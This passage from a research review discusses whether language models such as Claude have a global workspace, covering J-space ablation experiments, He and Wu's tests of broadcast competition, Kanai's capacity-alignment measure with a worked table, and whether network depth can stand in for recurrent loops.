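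There is some evidence about what affects whether a concept enters the J-space. A concept usually appeared there when a prompt merely mentioned it, and telling Claude to concentrate on it made only a modest difference. Telling Claude that the concept was irrelevant kept it out more often, while telling Claude not to think about it had little effect.

But these instructions come from the prompt, so they don't show that the J-space's own contents control what enters it next. The best evidence of control comes from an experiment on avoiding a word. Claude read a description that implied a country without naming it, such as a trip with croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower. It then had to name either that country or a different one.

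The researchers removed the J-lens vector for the implied country, here "France", from layers 38 to 54. Claude could still name France when asked for the country described, but when asked for a different country, it wrongly answered "France" about five times as often as before. The result covers 63 such items, and an equally large change to the vector for another item in the same category had a smaller effect. So the early "France" content affects what happens next by helping keep "France" out of the answer. This is an effect on the output, and the researchers didn't test whether the same content also controls what enters the J-space.

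A similar experiment could directly test whether one content controls another's entry into the J-space. During silent arithmetic, words such as "calculate" appear there at earlier layers than the numbers do. If removing "calculate" prevented the answer from entering, while removing an equally strong unrelated word did not, that would be evidence of such control.

### Use without competition, and competition without use

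A system with one workspace property may lack others. He and Wu (2026), in *Does the Workspace Do the Work?*, give an example in small language models that they built. They move a message from one input to another and check whether the receiver ignores it, repeats the sender's answer or combines the message with its own memory.

The models have four modules that can communicate only through a shared workspace. Normally, each module writes a packet $p_e$, and learned weights $\pi_e$ determine how much each packet contributes to the broadcast:

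$$b = \sum_e \pi_e\, p_e$$

The packets' weights and the weight of an empty option add up to 1, so a larger share for one packet leaves less for the others. In four further models, He and Wu fixed all five weights at 1/5. Every packet then had an equal share of every broadcast, so the packets no longer competed.

Receivers didn't need competition to use the content. After a transplant, they still combined the new message with what they had in memory. The message changed what they looked up, as it did in the models with learned competition.

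Competition for a broadcast doesn't guarantee that the modules use it either. In another version with the same kind of competitive broadcast, one module could read all the facts and learned to answer the questions alone. When He and Wu set everything the modules received from the broadcast to zero, the two models of this kind still gave 2,017 correct answers out of 2,048. Replacing the broadcast with one from another input changed none of the 2,048 answers.

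The result for uniform weights may not extend to larger systems. Only two of the four modules in the main design have facts to contribute, so an equal mixture is easy to read. With 50 modules writing unrelated information, the same rule would give every packet a weight of about 2 per cent, and receivers might be unable to pick out the relevant ones. Competition could then become necessary in practice. He and Wu list ignition and capacity limits among the properties that still need this kind of test.

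### A mathematical measure of coordination

Kanai (2026), in *A Control-Theoretic Formulation of Global Workspace Theory*, tries to define a workspace by what passes through it. He splits a network into a candidate and the remainder, then asks which patterns in the candidate the remainder can produce, and which of the candidate's patterns affect the remainder afterwards. A pattern has to be in both groups to carry anything from one specialist to another.

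The candidate's *capacity*, $C$, is the most it could pass on given how strongly it receives and sends. Its *alignment*, $A$, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of this capacity that it actually achieves. The strength of the signal passing through is

$$Q = C \times A.$$

Suppose a candidate has two nodes. The first receives signals from the rest of the network, and the second sends signals to it, both with strength 1. If the nodes aren't linked, the capacity is 1 but the alignment is 0, because signals that enter the first node can't reach the second. Adding a link from the first node to the second raises the alignment to 1, provided the calculation allows enough time for signals to cross it.

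The last two parts of what Kanai calls the signature measure how many independent patterns the candidate can pass on and how evenly it connects different pairs of specialist modules. He tested the signature on an artificial network of 64 nodes, in which he had planted a four-node workspace and several look-alikes. The score in the last column is the product of the four parts, with the number of patterns first divided by the node count of four.

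| Four-node candidate | Capacity | Alignment | Independent patterns | Breadth | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted workspace | 3.70 | 0.98 | 3.84 | 0.93 | 3.24 |
| Dense hub | 2.88 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.67 |
| Two receivers and two senders | 2.78 | 0.15 | 2.96 | 0.83 | 0.25 |

The dense hub has strong links and reaches many pairs of modules, but it can pass on only one pattern. It could signal to every module that something had become louder or quieter, but not whether that thing was a dog or a cat. Among all 635,376 possible groups of four nodes, the planted workspace ranked only 36th by total link strength, while the hub ranked above every other group that contained none of the planted nodes. Kanai's score and betweenness both ranked the planted workspace first, though he attributes the betweenness result to how he wired this particular network.

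This is a good measure of two-way exchange, but it leaves out competition, which is also part of coordination. In the linear version, the response to two inputs together is the sum of the responses to each alone, so neither input can block the other. Kanai acknowledges that his formulation doesn't explain how contents compete, why access is serial or how one content suppresses another.

His nonlinear version offers a way forward. There, the route through the candidate can depend on the network's current state, and Kanai suggests that ignition is a sudden rise in alignment, which makes use of capacity that was already present. He also predicts that a first target should temporarily reduce the capacity available to a second. That prediction could supply a definition of competition. Measure how strongly content B passes through the candidate when content A is absent, then measure it again with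 A present:

$$\text{competition} = 1 - \frac{Q_B(\text{A present})}{Q_B(\text{A absent})}$$

If A reduces the value for B from 4 to 1, the competition is 0.75. A value near 0 means the two contents hardly interfere. Nobody has tested this ratio. It would have to be measured using interventions, because a hidden common cause could produce the same change in recordings.

A more immediate problem with using the combined score to measure coordination is that it rose in unconscious animals. Kanai applied the signature to recordings from the surface of four macaques' brains before and during deep anaesthesia. For candidates of four recording sites, the strength of the signal passing through roughly doubled under anaesthesia, while alignment fell by about 9 per cent. The combined score therefore rose, probably because slow, strong waves make brain activity easier to predict. This result supports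 Kanai's recommendation to keep the parts of the signature separate.

### Whether depth can replace a loop

Kanai's definition assumes that the specialists that write to a workspace can also read from it. As Tait objected, that can't happen within a single forward pass of a transformer.

Gurnee and colleagues argue that this may matter less than it seems. A feedforward network with enough layers can reproduce what a recurrent network does by using a new layer for each step of the loop. If one cycle of choosing a content, broadcasting it and acting on it took nine layers, the band from layer 38 to 92 would have room for six cycles. The brain can keep a thought going for much longer because its loops can run repeatedly through the same cells.

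For any computation longer than one forward pass, Claude has to write tokens and read them back, and one of Gurnee and colleagues' experiments suggests that it does. Removing J-space content hurt Claude's performance on school mathematics problems far more when it had to answer directly than when it could write out its working, because the text then held some of the intermediate results. A claim about coordination should therefore specify whether it covers one forward pass or the whole process of writing an answer, since the written text may do part of what the theory assigns to the workspace.

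Researchers could test how many dependent choices a model can make in a single pass by giving it problems that take two, four, eight or more choices in a row, each dependent on the last, without letting it write out its working. If depth substitutes for a loop, accuracy should hold up to some number of choices and then fall, however much the model knows about each step. To connect that limit to the J-space, researchers would also need to swap an early choice and check that every later choice changes to match.
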